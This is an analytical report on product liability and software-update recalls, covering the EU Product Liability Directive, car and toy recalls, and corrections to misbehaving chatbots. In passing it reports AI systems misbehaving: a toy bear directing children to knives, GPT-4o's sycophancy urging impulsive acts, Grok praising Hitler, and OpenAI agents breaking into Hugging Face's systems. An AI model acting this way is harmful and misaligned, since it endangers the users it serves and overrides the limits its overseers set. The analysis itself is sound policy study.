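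A company can't make a defective product safe by listing everything that might go wrong. A notice that a chatbot makes mistakes may affect what people expect from it, but wouldn't excuse a reply that recommends a lethal dose.

Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features affects its safety. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council add that a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour". This counters a company's argument that nobody programmed the bear's reply about knives. Many chatbots don't learn from each conversation, and their models stay the same until the company replaces them, so the learning factor applies less clearly to them than to a bear that stores memories of a child and adapts to them.

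Whether a product is defective also depends on the needs of its intended users and on any reasonably foreseeable use, including the predictable behavior of children. For example, a sentence about knives could be harmless in a cooking app but make a toy defective.

Courts also consider breaches of safety rules, including cybersecurity rules, when deciding whether a product is defective. If a known flaw let strangers speak to a child through a toy bear, a court could find the bear defective for that reason.

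Courts must also consider recalls and other safety measures, whether an authority ordered them or the company chose them. These measures don't create a presumption of defect, and a safer later version doesn't by itself make the earlier one defective. A company that retrains its model after an accident therefore doesn't automatically lose, but the judge may consider the retraining. This approach falls between the US federal and Californian rules on later fixes.

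### Liability for updates, and for missing ones

Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. They lose this defense if the defect comes from software, an update or a connected digital service within their control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

A manufacturer keeps control of a product for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through another company. Suppose a toy company checks its supplier's AI model in March and the supplier replaces it with a worse one in June. If the toy company agreed to let the supplier make updates, it is liable for the June version as well.

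The PLD makes the company liable if a product becomes unsafe for lack of an update and someone gets hurt, but it doesn't require anyone to provide updates. The preamble mentions only security vulnerabilities here, while the article covers safety in general. A family could argue that the toy company should have corrected the bear's conversation as soon as another parent complained, and the company could reply that legislators had security patches in mind. If the model is hosted, the family may not need this argument, because the model that gave the reply is itself software within the company's control.

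Continuing control also weakens the development risk defense, under which a manufacturer isn't liable if the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. The old directive's test was what people could have known when the product entered circulation. The new one also refers to the whole period when the manufacturer controlled the product. A company that sells a talking bear in 2027 could hardly use this defense for the bear's answer about knives, because a consumer group reported the same problem in another bear in November 2025.

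Under the PLD, no contract can limit a company's liability to an injured person. OpenAI could not use its terms of use, which it cites against Adam Raine's parents in California, to exclude that liability. A court could still reduce or refuse compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the harm, and OpenAI would probably argue that a user who bypassed its safeguards was at fault.

Claimants have three years to sue once they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product goes on the market, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

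### Which harm counts

Only people, not companies, can claim under the PLD, and only for certain kinds of harm. The examples below assume that a defect caused the harm.

| Harm | Does it count? | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death or bodily injury | Yes | A child cuts a hand after following a toy's directions |
| Psychological damage | If it is medically recognized | A user develops clinical depression |
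| Damage to property | Yes, except to the defective product itself or to property used only for work | A connected oven sets fire to a kitchen |
| Loss or corruption of data | If the data isn't used for work | An AI agent deletes family photos that have no backup |
| Financial loss alone | No | An AI agent makes a bad investment |
| Discrimination or a breach of privacy | Not by itself | A hiring tool rejects women |

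The 1985 directive covered property damage only above 500 ecus, the unit that preceded the euro. The new directive removes this threshold.

The directive oddly distinguishes between property and data that people use both privately and for work. If a defective program makes a laptop overheat, an owner who uses the laptop and its files for both purposes can claim for the laptop but not for the files. Legislators excluded such files because they feared too many lawsuits.

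Psychological damage is the kind of damage most relevant to chatbots. The preamble requires that it be medically certified, affect the person's general health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. Michot and Kristensen find it unclear which conditions will qualify and whether courts will demand a specialist's diagnosis. They expect the inclusion of psychological damage to matter more in Italy, which restricts such claims, than in Germany, where courts already compensate appreciable psychological harm.

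A child could have a claim if the bear caused an anxiety disorder, but not if the child only preferred the bear to other children, even if the parents were right to worry. The PLD therefore covers part of the dependence problem, and more than the current leaders of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission think their own law covers.

The exclusion of financial loss matters most for AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), an article from a French AI news site, contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's policy of leaving customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. Customers would still bear those losses under the directive, because a company that sells an agent under its own brand would be liable without fault if the agent injured someone, but not if it only lost a customer's money. To recover that money, customers would have to rely on contract law or prove fault under national law.

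### How claimants can get evidence

The claimant must prove the defect, the damage, and that the defect caused the damage. This is difficult when the company holds the model, logs and test results, so the PLD helps claimants in two ways.

Under the directive, courts must be able to order companies to disclose evidence. A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The company must then hand over relevant evidence, but only as much as is necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees them. According to the preamble, the company may have to create new documents by compiling or sorting the evidence it already has. For example, a family might ask for a summary of every conversation in which the bear mentioned knives. Americans already have broad powers to demand documents, but claimants in many EU countries have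 had far weaker ones.

Courts must also presume some facts unless the company disproves them. They must presume a defect if:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that happened
- an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm

Once a claimant has established a defect, courts must presume that it caused the harm if the harm is typical of that defect.

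The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle, the kind of accident that injured Gladys Escola in California. A fluent but dangerous answer is harder to call a malfunction, because the bear is supposed to talk. The presumption about safety rules may be more useful. Michot and Kristensen note that it could apply to a company that breaks the EU's AI Act or Cyber Resilience Act. However, the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI in toys won't apply until August 2028.

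The court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but still faces excessive difficulty proving them after disclosure, especially because of technical complexity. The preamble lists machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to qualify for the presumption.

This could decide cases where the evidence is statistical. In the American example, the plaintiff could show an 80% chance that a safer design would have prevented the dangerous answer. Some EU countries normally require a higher probability than American civil courts do, so 80% might not be enough there. But 80% should be enough to show that something is "likely". The company could then try to rebut the presumption, for instance by replaying the conversation.

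### Is the bear's answer information?

Suppose a four-year-old in Lyon asks an AI toy bear where the knives are, follows its directions to a drawer and cuts a hand badly. The toy is a product, the model is a component, and the cut is a personal injury. The child's decision to open the drawer is foreseeable. A parent's carelessness in leaving the knives within reach probably wouldn't reduce the child's compensation, because the Directive treats a third party's contribution differently from the injured person's own fault.

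The company's best defense is the preamble's statement that information is not a product and that product liability shouldn't cover content such as media files, e-books or mere source code. The company would argue that the bear's answer is a true statement about a kitchen, no different from the same statement in an e-book. It would also cite *Krone*, in which the Court of Justice held that bad health advice did not make a newspaper defective.

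The family would reply that they are suing over the toy and its software, and that the toy's answer is only how the defect showed itself. The PLD covers damage that software causes "through its execution", and the model generates a new reply each time, whereas an e-book contains fixed text that an author wrote. The preamble's discussion of unexpected behavior would also have little effect on chatbots and talking toys if nothing they said counted as behavior.

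The traffic data example also supports the family's case. A report that a road is clear is information, yet legislators treated a continuous supply of such reports as a component of a navigation system. This suggests that the PLD doesn't cover information supplied as content, but can cover information that a product needs to function. The bear needs its replies much as a navigation system needs traffic data. The comparison isn't exact, because drivers rely on a navigation system for directions, while people don't buy the bear for help finding knives.

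The family has the better argument about the bear, especially since the exclusion of information appears only in the directive's preamble. A general chatbot on a phone is harder to classify. It resembles the faulty compass in *Winter* if it looks at a photograph of a poisonous mushroom and recommends eating it. But when it accurately summarizes a bad diet book, the harm comes from the book's ideas, and a court could reasonably treat the summary as information. National courts will probably disagree about cases in between until the Court of Justice rules.

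### Does one dangerous answer condemn every copy?

In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice considered whether a product can be defective because others like it are. Two patients in Germany had their pacemakers replaced after the manufacturer issued an urgent safety warning. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*, the patients' insurer relied on expert evidence that this model was 17 to 20 times as likely as normal to fail early. The company answered that nobody had established whether these two pacemakers were faulty.

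The Court held that a court may classify all products in a group as defective if they have a potential defect, without proof of a defect in each. It also treated the cost of surgery to replace a suspect pacemaker as recoverable damage. It reasoned partly that people are entitled to expect particularly high safety from such devices because of their "abnormal potential for damage" (Melnitchouk, Pearl and McAdams, 2015).

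Lawyers disagreed about how far the ruling reached. In Principle's *New criterion for evaluating product safety* read it broadly, as holding that the probability of a defect can make a product defective. West (2015), in *Defective Products*, argued that it covered only products with special functions, vulnerable users and an abnormally high potential for damage. The PLD's preamble now mentions the principle and gives life-sustaining medical devices as its example of products that raise particularly high expectations. West's reading would probably exclude a talking bear, because nobody's life depends on it, even though its users are vulnerable.

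Claimants may not need the pacemaker ruling in cases about AI models. Two pacemakers from the same factory can differ, so a fault in one doesn't prove a fault in the other. Copies of the same AI model have the same parameters. If a court finds that the model's design makes a toy defective, every toy with the same model and settings has that defect.

Proving that the design is defective is harder. The insurer in *Boston Scientific* relied on a failure rate, and one dangerous answer doesn't establish a rate. Suppose the bear gives a dangerous answer in 1 of every 200,000 conversations. A child who had 20 conversations a day would have 7,300 in a year, and about a 1 in 28 chance of hearing at least one dangerous answer. If a feasible design cut the rate to 1 in a million, the yearly chance would fall to about 1 in 137. A court could compare these figures as it compared pacemakers, but talking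 toys don't yet have an expected failure rate, as pacemakers do.

A finding about one product also wouldn't determine whether other products that use the model are defective. The toy company might use different instructions and filters from those in a cooking app, and the public expects different things from a toy. The defect would be in the bear as the company configured it, even if both products used identical copies of the model.

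Families whose bears had never said anything dangerous would gain little from such a finding, because switching off a bear costs nothing, whereas replacing a pacemaker requires surgery. The PLD also doesn't compensate for the defective product itself, so these families would have to seek a refund under other law.

### Some countries will miss the deadline

A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, which all 27 EU countries had to adopt by 9 December 2026. In a post last updated on 17 August, the law firm Covington reported that Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania had adopted theirs. Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Sweden had published bills.

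Germany has since adopted its new product liability law. Parliament passed it on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. Austria's justice ministry sent a draft to parliament only in late October. By 4 December, the Austrian parliament's website listed neither a government bill nor a vote.

The delay could matter to injured people because they generally can't rely on a directive directly against a company. Unless parliament made the new law retroactive, an Austrian court would have to apply the old national law, interpreting it in line with the new directive as far as the old law's wording allowed.

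The PLD is meant to create the same rules across the EU, but Covington found differences between the national bills that implement it. Finland's bill has no development risk defense, while most other countries Covington reviewed kept it. Denmark's bill lets courts order companies to create new documents from existing information, while Finland's covers only how companies present evidence they already have. The Dutch bill doesn't expressly require medical recognition of psychological harm. The same chatbot case could therefore be easier to win in one country than in another.

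### The liability law that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. Claimants would still have had to show that a company had breached a duty of care. But courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that the company's fault caused the system's output. The directive could have helped claimants recover losses that the PLD doesn't cover, such as those from discrimination, where national law allows compensation. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law.

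On 22 October 2026, the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the Socialists and Democrats group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the directive back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and that the law makes its manufacturer pay. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI.

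Arba Kokalari, a Swedish center-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the Socialists and Greens were living on "a completely different planet". She argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full set of rules, some of which have yet to take effect. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had repeatedly said at a summit in Dublin a week earlier that the AI Act was sufficient to address the risks from autonomous agents, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

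The comparison with a phone charger is weaker than it sounds, because the PLD already makes AI companies liable without fault for the kinds of injury a charger causes. Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The PLD wouldn't help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. OpenAI could also argue that a model still in testing was not on the EU market.

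Kokalari's answer doesn't address this gap. The AI Act lets authorities investigate and fine companies, but it gives victims no general right to compensation. Hugging Face could sue under national law if it could prove fault, so the dispute is partly about whether ordinary courts need new rules of evidence for such cases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

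## When a software update is the recall

Companies have used software updates to repair recalled products in the United States for more than a decade. The CPSC has overseen a few of these recalls, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety under a different statute, has overseen far more. An update can reach a whole fleet of cars within days, but several updates have only partly removed the danger, and one Waymo sent to its robotaxis in 2025 created a new hazard.

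### Nest switches off a feature

In November 2013 Nest Labs began selling the Nest Protect, a smoke and carbon monoxide alarm. If cooking smoke set it off, the owner could silence it by waving an arm nearby. The company later realized that people moving around during a real fire might accidentally do the same and delay the alarm. It had no reports that this had happened.

On 3 April 2014, Nest disclosed the problem, sent an update that turned off the waving feature, stopped sales and offered refunds. Seven weeks later, the CPSC announced a recall of about 440,000 alarms. According to Time's *Nest’s Smoke Detector ‘Recall’ Doesn’t Mean You Need to Send Yours Back*, the agency's technicians had spent a few weeks examining the fix before approving it.

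The update installed itself on alarms that had an internet connection and a linked Nest account. The CPSC's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke CO Alarms* (2014) told other owners to connect their alarms immediately, and told all owners to check in the Nest app that the button for the feature was off and grayed out. Owners who had never set up an account most needed that advice, but they were the hardest to reach because Nest may have had no contact details for them.

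Few software remedies are as easy to check as turning this feature off. Movement could no longer silence the alarm, and the alarm still detected smoke. Nest planned to restore the feature in a later update, which would be harder to verify because someone would have to test whether the new version could distinguish a person waving from a person running for the door.

### Onewheel adds a warning and Peloton adds a lock

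The Onewheel is an electric skateboard that balances its rider on a single wheel. If the rider pushes it past its limits, it can stop balancing and throw them off. Its maker, Future Motion, had received dozens of reports of incidents, including four deaths between 2019 and 2021 and injuries such as paralysis. The CPSC's *Future Motion Recalls Onewheel Self-Balancing Electric Skateboards Due to Crash Hazard* (2023) covered every model, about 300,000 boards.

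For the four newer models, the remedy was new firmware that makes the board buzz when the rider nears its limits or the battery runs low. Future Motion contacted all the buyers it knew of. Owners had to install the firmware through a phone app. Some owners waited up to six weeks for it, and the CPSC told them not to ride in the meantime. The two oldest models got no update, but their owners could receive part of the price as store credit if they proved they had disposed of the board.

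The buzz is a warning, so the board can still throw a rider who ignores it or notices it too late. The CPSC's notice gives no test results and no estimate of how many falls the buzz would prevent.

Peloton's Tread+ treadmill had a more obviously physical hazard. Its moving belt could pull children, pets and objects under the rear of the machine, and a six-year-old died that way. In April 2021 the CPSC warned families with small children to stop using it. At least one accident apparently happened while a parent was running, so the agency said locking the treadmill between workouts would not be enough. Peloton called the warning "inaccurate and misleading".

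Less than three weeks later, Peloton agreed to recall about 125,000 treadmills. The CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021) announced a full refund for the machine, which cost about $4,295. For owners who preferred to keep it, Peloton would move it to a room that children couldn't enter. The company was also adding software that locked the treadmill after each use until someone typed a four-digit code.

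The lock could stop a child from starting the treadmill alone, but as the CPSC had already explained, it could not protect a child standing behind the moving belt while a parent used the treadmill. A hardware repair for that danger came two years later. The CPSC's *Peloton Tread+ Rear Guard Repair Approved* (2023) describes a guard that swings away when it touches a person or object, cuts the power and slows the belt.

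Between the recall and the guard's approval, Peloton received 279 more incident reports, including 61 of injuries. These figures are weak evidence about the lock because some people may have been reporting older accidents after hearing about the recall, and the totals don't separate treadmills with the lock from those without it.

### Tesla updates two million cars

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for example because data was missing or another driver was at fault. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In the rest, the car left the road, either in slippery conditions or after the driver accidentally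 switched off Autopilot's steering. Foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive, given how much of the driving it did.

On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars and accepted that Autopilot's controls might not prevent misuse. The remedy had five parts:

- an optional setting that makes the car slow more noticeably if the driver accidentally overrides the steering, because the cruise control then switches off too
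- stricter checks on the driver's attention near traffic controls off the highway
- closer monitoring just after the driver turns on Autopilot
- a one-week suspension of Autopilot for drivers with repeated warnings for inattention
- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in two of the models

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy is adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes, including all three of the earlier types, in cars that already had the update. Twenty crashes among two million cars don't prove the update failed, because it may have prevented others. To find out, the agency needed to know how far people had driven with and without the update, so it asked Tesla for that mileage week by week in *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). It also asked whether Tesla had ever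 estimated how many crashes each change would prevent.

The agency's other concerns were harder for Tesla to answer. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when warnings began before and after the update. The setting that makes the car slow more noticeably was off by default in cars already on the road, and testers could change it while driving. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who studies automated vehicles, told the Associated Press that he "struggled to believe" much analysis showed the changes would improve safety (Fortune, 2024).

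Tesla had also changed part of the remedy after releasing it, adjusting how sensitively the system monitors drivers just after they turn on Autopilot. Test results for the original remedy might therefore no longer apply, a problem that doesn't arise when the remedy is a physical part such as a metal guard.

Another Tesla recall went more smoothly. In early 2025, Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars from the 2023 model year because they could lose power steering assistance. It repaired them over the air, and NHTSA closed its analysis in June 2026, as Quartz (2026) reported. Engineers can measure whether steering assistance works much more easily than they can measure whether a change in warnings makes two million people watch the road.

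### A Waymo update creates a hazard

Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, so any driving mistake is a mistake by the company's system. Because Waymo owns the cars, it can update all of them without asking anybody.

Waymo's cars are programmed not to block priority vehicles such as buses. This caused no trouble around school buses until 20 August 2025, when Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while children might still be crossing. Waymo entered the release dates of the faulty software and of its replacement in the form's fields for production dates.

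The first known case happened on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo validated the update itself and decided on a recall only in December, when every affected car already had the new software.

Waymo's software update may not have stopped its vehicles from illegally passing school buses. Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated its software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 of the vehicles because most of the known violations had happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

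The violation count can't show whether the update helped, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and about ten months of school followed it. Suppose the update cut the monthly number of violations by three-quarters. Two months at the old rate would produce as many violations as eight months at the new one, so slightly more than half would still come after the fix. The count does show that the cars were still passing school buses after the update, and NHTSA is now trying to find out why.

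Waymo also had to recall its cars more than once over closed freeway lanes. In April and May 2026, 13 of its cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. Some failed to recognize the zone, while others prioritized avoiding a different hazard. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving, began updating the cars on 16 June, started returning them to freeways on 25 June, and had updated all 3,871 by 29 June. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted this as the company's sixth recall.

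Waymo's cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Nobody was hurt. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

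Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Its remedy wasn't finished, so Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The other concerned police officers directing traffic by hand. A Waymo car had been in a collision after it followed an officer's directions and something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this second recall on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

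Keeping the cars off freeways, like turning off Nest's waving feature, is a crude remedy, but it is easy to verify and works as long as the company keeps it in place. The June update was more ambitious because it was supposed to let the cars keep using freeways and handle closed lanes correctly. Later incidents suggest it didn't cover enough of the situations a car can meet on freeways.

### How many products an update reaches

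Software updates reach a far larger share of recalled cars than repair shops usually do. The Tesla figures come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The last row comes from GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, and covers mostly physical repairs.

| Recall | How the fix reached the cars | Share fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo, school buses (2025) | Waymo updated its own fleet | 100% before it filed the recall |
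| Waymo, construction zones (2026) | Waymo updated its own fleet | 100% within two weeks of the first updates |
| Tesla, Autopilot (2023) | Over-the-air update to customers' cars | 89.7% in the first quarterly report, 98.8% by January 2026 |
| All passenger vehicles recalled in 2018 | Mostly visits to a dealer | 69% by 2021 |

NHTSA's *2025 annual recall completion rates* warns against comparing recalls in this way, because rates also depend on the age of the vehicles, the subject of the recall and the supply of parts. Even so, newer cars alone can't explain a gap as large as this one, about 30 percentage points, since the Autopilot recall went back to the 2012 model year. The main reason is probably that owners didn't have to visit a dealer. CarScoops reported that updates resolved 99.2% of Tesla's recalls in 2024, while 4.8 million Fords needed in-person repairs that year.

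The 98.8% figure overstates how many drivers the Autopilot recall protects. In its reports, Tesla counts a car as fixed once it has the update, even if the owner never turned on the optional setting. NHTSA had to ask separately how many cars had that setting on.

Some products, including the oldest Onewheels, can't run the update. NHTSA is looking into the same problem with Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. In several crashes, the system failed to detect in time that conditions such as glare or dust had impaired its cameras. Tesla has since developed a better way to detect this, and NHTSA (2026) plans to find out which cars are compatible with it.

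A company may also have to repeat a repair that looked complete. In May 2025 Volvo recalled 413,151 cars over faulty rearview camera software. It had repaired more than 92% of them by December, when it replaced the fix with a new one and the number of cars counted as repaired went back to zero, according to AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*. The site, a consultancy's tracker of NHTSA data, counted 232 software recalls in 2025 and classed 13.4% of them as rework of earlier fixes. It also describes a fire risk in nearly 700,000 vehicles that took five recalls over three years, of which only the last included new fuel injectors as well as software. The consultancy sells advice on such problems and so has a reason to stress them, but the fuel injector case resembles Peloton's, where software also came first and the part that dealt with the hazard came years later.

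NHTSA (2025) lists every recall remedied by an over-the-air update as high-risk, along with recalls involving air bags or more than 150,000 light vehicles.

### Should an update count as a recall?

Many people think a recalled product is one they have to send back. In February 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that using the word "recall" for an over-the-air update was "anachronistic and just flat wrong". EU law is closer to Musk's usage because it uses "recall" only for measures to get a product back.

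The Nest case shows how confusing the American use of "recall" can be. Time called the announcement a recall but put the word in quotation marks in its headline. There was a formal recall, with a recall number, but TechRadar's *Nest Protect smoke alarm not formally recalled as software update goes out* blamed the CPSC's "confusing" press release and told readers that there would be no formal recall. An owner who misunderstood the word might have taken down a working smoke alarm and mailed it back, leaving the house with no alarm.

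Regulators care about the word "recall" mainly because of the duties that come with it. In September 2021 Tesla sent out an update that helped Autopilot detect the lights of emergency vehicles in the dark, but did not file a recall. NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla on 12 October to ask about the update. It reminded the company that a maker must notify the agency within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect. The agency wrote that this duty also applies to updates that reduce a defect posing "an unreasonable risk" to safety. Morris (2021), writing in Fortune, described rising tension between Tesla and the agency, and Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall* called it a "simmering clash".

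If a company fixes a hazard without telling anyone, the product may be as safe as it would have been after a recall, but outsiders have no good way to find out. Because Waymo filed a recall over school buses, the public knows which release caused the problem, how it happened, and when the company learned about it. The filing also gave NHTSA a specific claim to test a year later, when it asked whether the remedy had worked.

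A recall also keeps a case open when the fix isn't ready. In May 2026 Waymo recalled cars that might slow down for a flooded road but not stop, a defect it describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had only an interim remedy. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) notes that the final remedy was still missing and requires Waymo to amend its report.

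Federal law also prohibits anyone from selling household goods under a CPSC recall, and an update has no such effect. In May 2014, a Nest alarm in a warehouse had no internet connection through which to receive an update, and neither did one being sold secondhand in its original box.

Makers are right that "recall" misleads people, and a term such as "safety update" would describe most of these cases better. That justifies changing the label but not dropping the notices and records. "Recall" still has some use when owners have to act. Onewheel owners need to install the firmware, and the word may get more attention than another request to update an app. Waymo passengers have nothing to install, and the company didn't have to notify owners because it owns all the cars.

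It is hard to decide which software updates require a recall. Carmakers release updates constantly, and many make driving a little safer. If each of these counted as an admission of a defect, companies might delay or drop them. For NHTSA, the decision depends on whether the update fixes a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, and the company judges this first.

That gives companies some control over the timing. Waymo's engineers identified the school bus problem in October 2025. On 24 November, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on behalf of NHTSA whether it had made a software fix and whether it would file a recall for it. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December, after comparing the cars' record with how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Waymo may have been planning to file anyway. NHTSA could ask because it already knew about the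 problem from news reports and an investigation it had opened in October. It can't ask about a fix for a hazard that nobody outside the company has noticed.

The same issue arose later, when Tesla sent out updates that were not among the five changes in the Autopilot recall. These updates were meant to reduce crashes on wet roads and collisions in turn lanes. NHTSA, which had raised both conditions with Tesla before the recall, asked the company why it had left them out. It also told Tesla to say whether it would now file a recall for the updates and, if not, to give its technical or legal reasons.

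NHTSA doesn't always insist on a recall. It investigated a feature that lets Tesla owners move their cars remotely, after some of the cars hit obstacles. Tesla responded with six updates, the last in November 2025, and the agency closed the case in April 2026 without a recall. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reported that the incidents were too rare and too minor to justify more action. According to Electrek, the agency said that closing the case did not mean it had concluded there was no defect, and it kept the right to reopen the case. Closing it seems a reasonable use of a small agency's time, since no one had reported a major crash. Without a recall, though, Tesla didn't have to file quarterly reports on how many cars had received the updates.

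## Can a model's behavior be recalled?

A company that hosts a model can withdraw a bad version from every user in about a day. It is much harder to notice the failure, to reach people who have already acted on bad replies, and to show that the new version is safer. In an ordinary recall, someone detects a hazard, works out which units have it, stops the supply, notifies owners, offers a remedy and checks that it worked. Three companies went through parts of this process with misbehaving models in 2025, none of them under a recall order.

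### Three corrections in 2025

On Thursday, 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The new version also fueled users' anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

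Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed more publicly because it answers people on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI released an update that accidentally restored old instructions. The next day Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies, removed the faulty code and apologized that Friday. The company said the update was live for 16 hours, in a statement that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes.

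The third case involved Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy that ran on GPT-4o. In tests by the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, Kumma discussed sexual fetishes, told testers where to find knives and explained how to light a match (Murray, Cross and colleagues, *Toyland Report 2025*, 2025). FoloToy withdrew the bear and the rest of its AI toys, according to CP24's *Sales of AI enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). It then audited them, strengthened its safeguards and gradually resumed sales.

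FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* stresses that no regulator required the pause and that "it was a choice." Engadget's *Sales of a teddy bear were suspended* reported that OpenAI had cut off FoloToy's access to its models, so the company may have had less choice than that suggests.

### Noticing the failure

Anyone on X could read Grok's posts, and xAI noticed them the next morning. GPT-4o flattered users in private conversations, but it affected so many people that the problem was clear within a weekend. Kumma talked to one family at a time, and its answers were exposed only when a consumer group asked it awkward questions.

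OpenAI's tests before release had missed the flattery. The model did well on automated tests of its behavior, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and sided with the users. Approval from users is weak evidence of safety here, since people tend to enjoy flattery. The developer Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's account to the postmortem that engineers write after an outage, but for a "personality bug".

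A weekend of monitoring would not reveal emotional dependence that takes months to develop. Short tests can also miss failures that appear only late in a conversation. PIRG tested seven toys in 2026 and found that the safety filters in two of them became less reliable as conversations went on, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). One of the two, the GoLabs AI Panda, gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives.

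### Which units are affected?

Identifying the affected products takes only a few lines for an ordinary plush bear. *Product Safety Information Notice on a Bear Plush Adorable Soft Toy* (2025), from Ireland's consumer protection agency, the CCPC, concerns a bear whose seams can come apart. It gives the model number and barcode, which a parent can check against the label, and says that all batches are affected, about 73 bears in the country.

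A hosted model has no batches, but the company can identify the affected version and period. For Grok, the period was the 16 hours after 11 p.m. on 7 July, which is more precise than the descriptions in many recalls of physical goods. The version has to include the model's instructions as well as the model, because xAI blamed the instructions, and the same model might have behaved acceptably with different ones.

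Outsiders may also disagree about when the problem began. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to an instruction xAI gave Grok over the July 4 weekend not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. If that instruction contributed, the affected period began days earlier than xAI's statement suggests.

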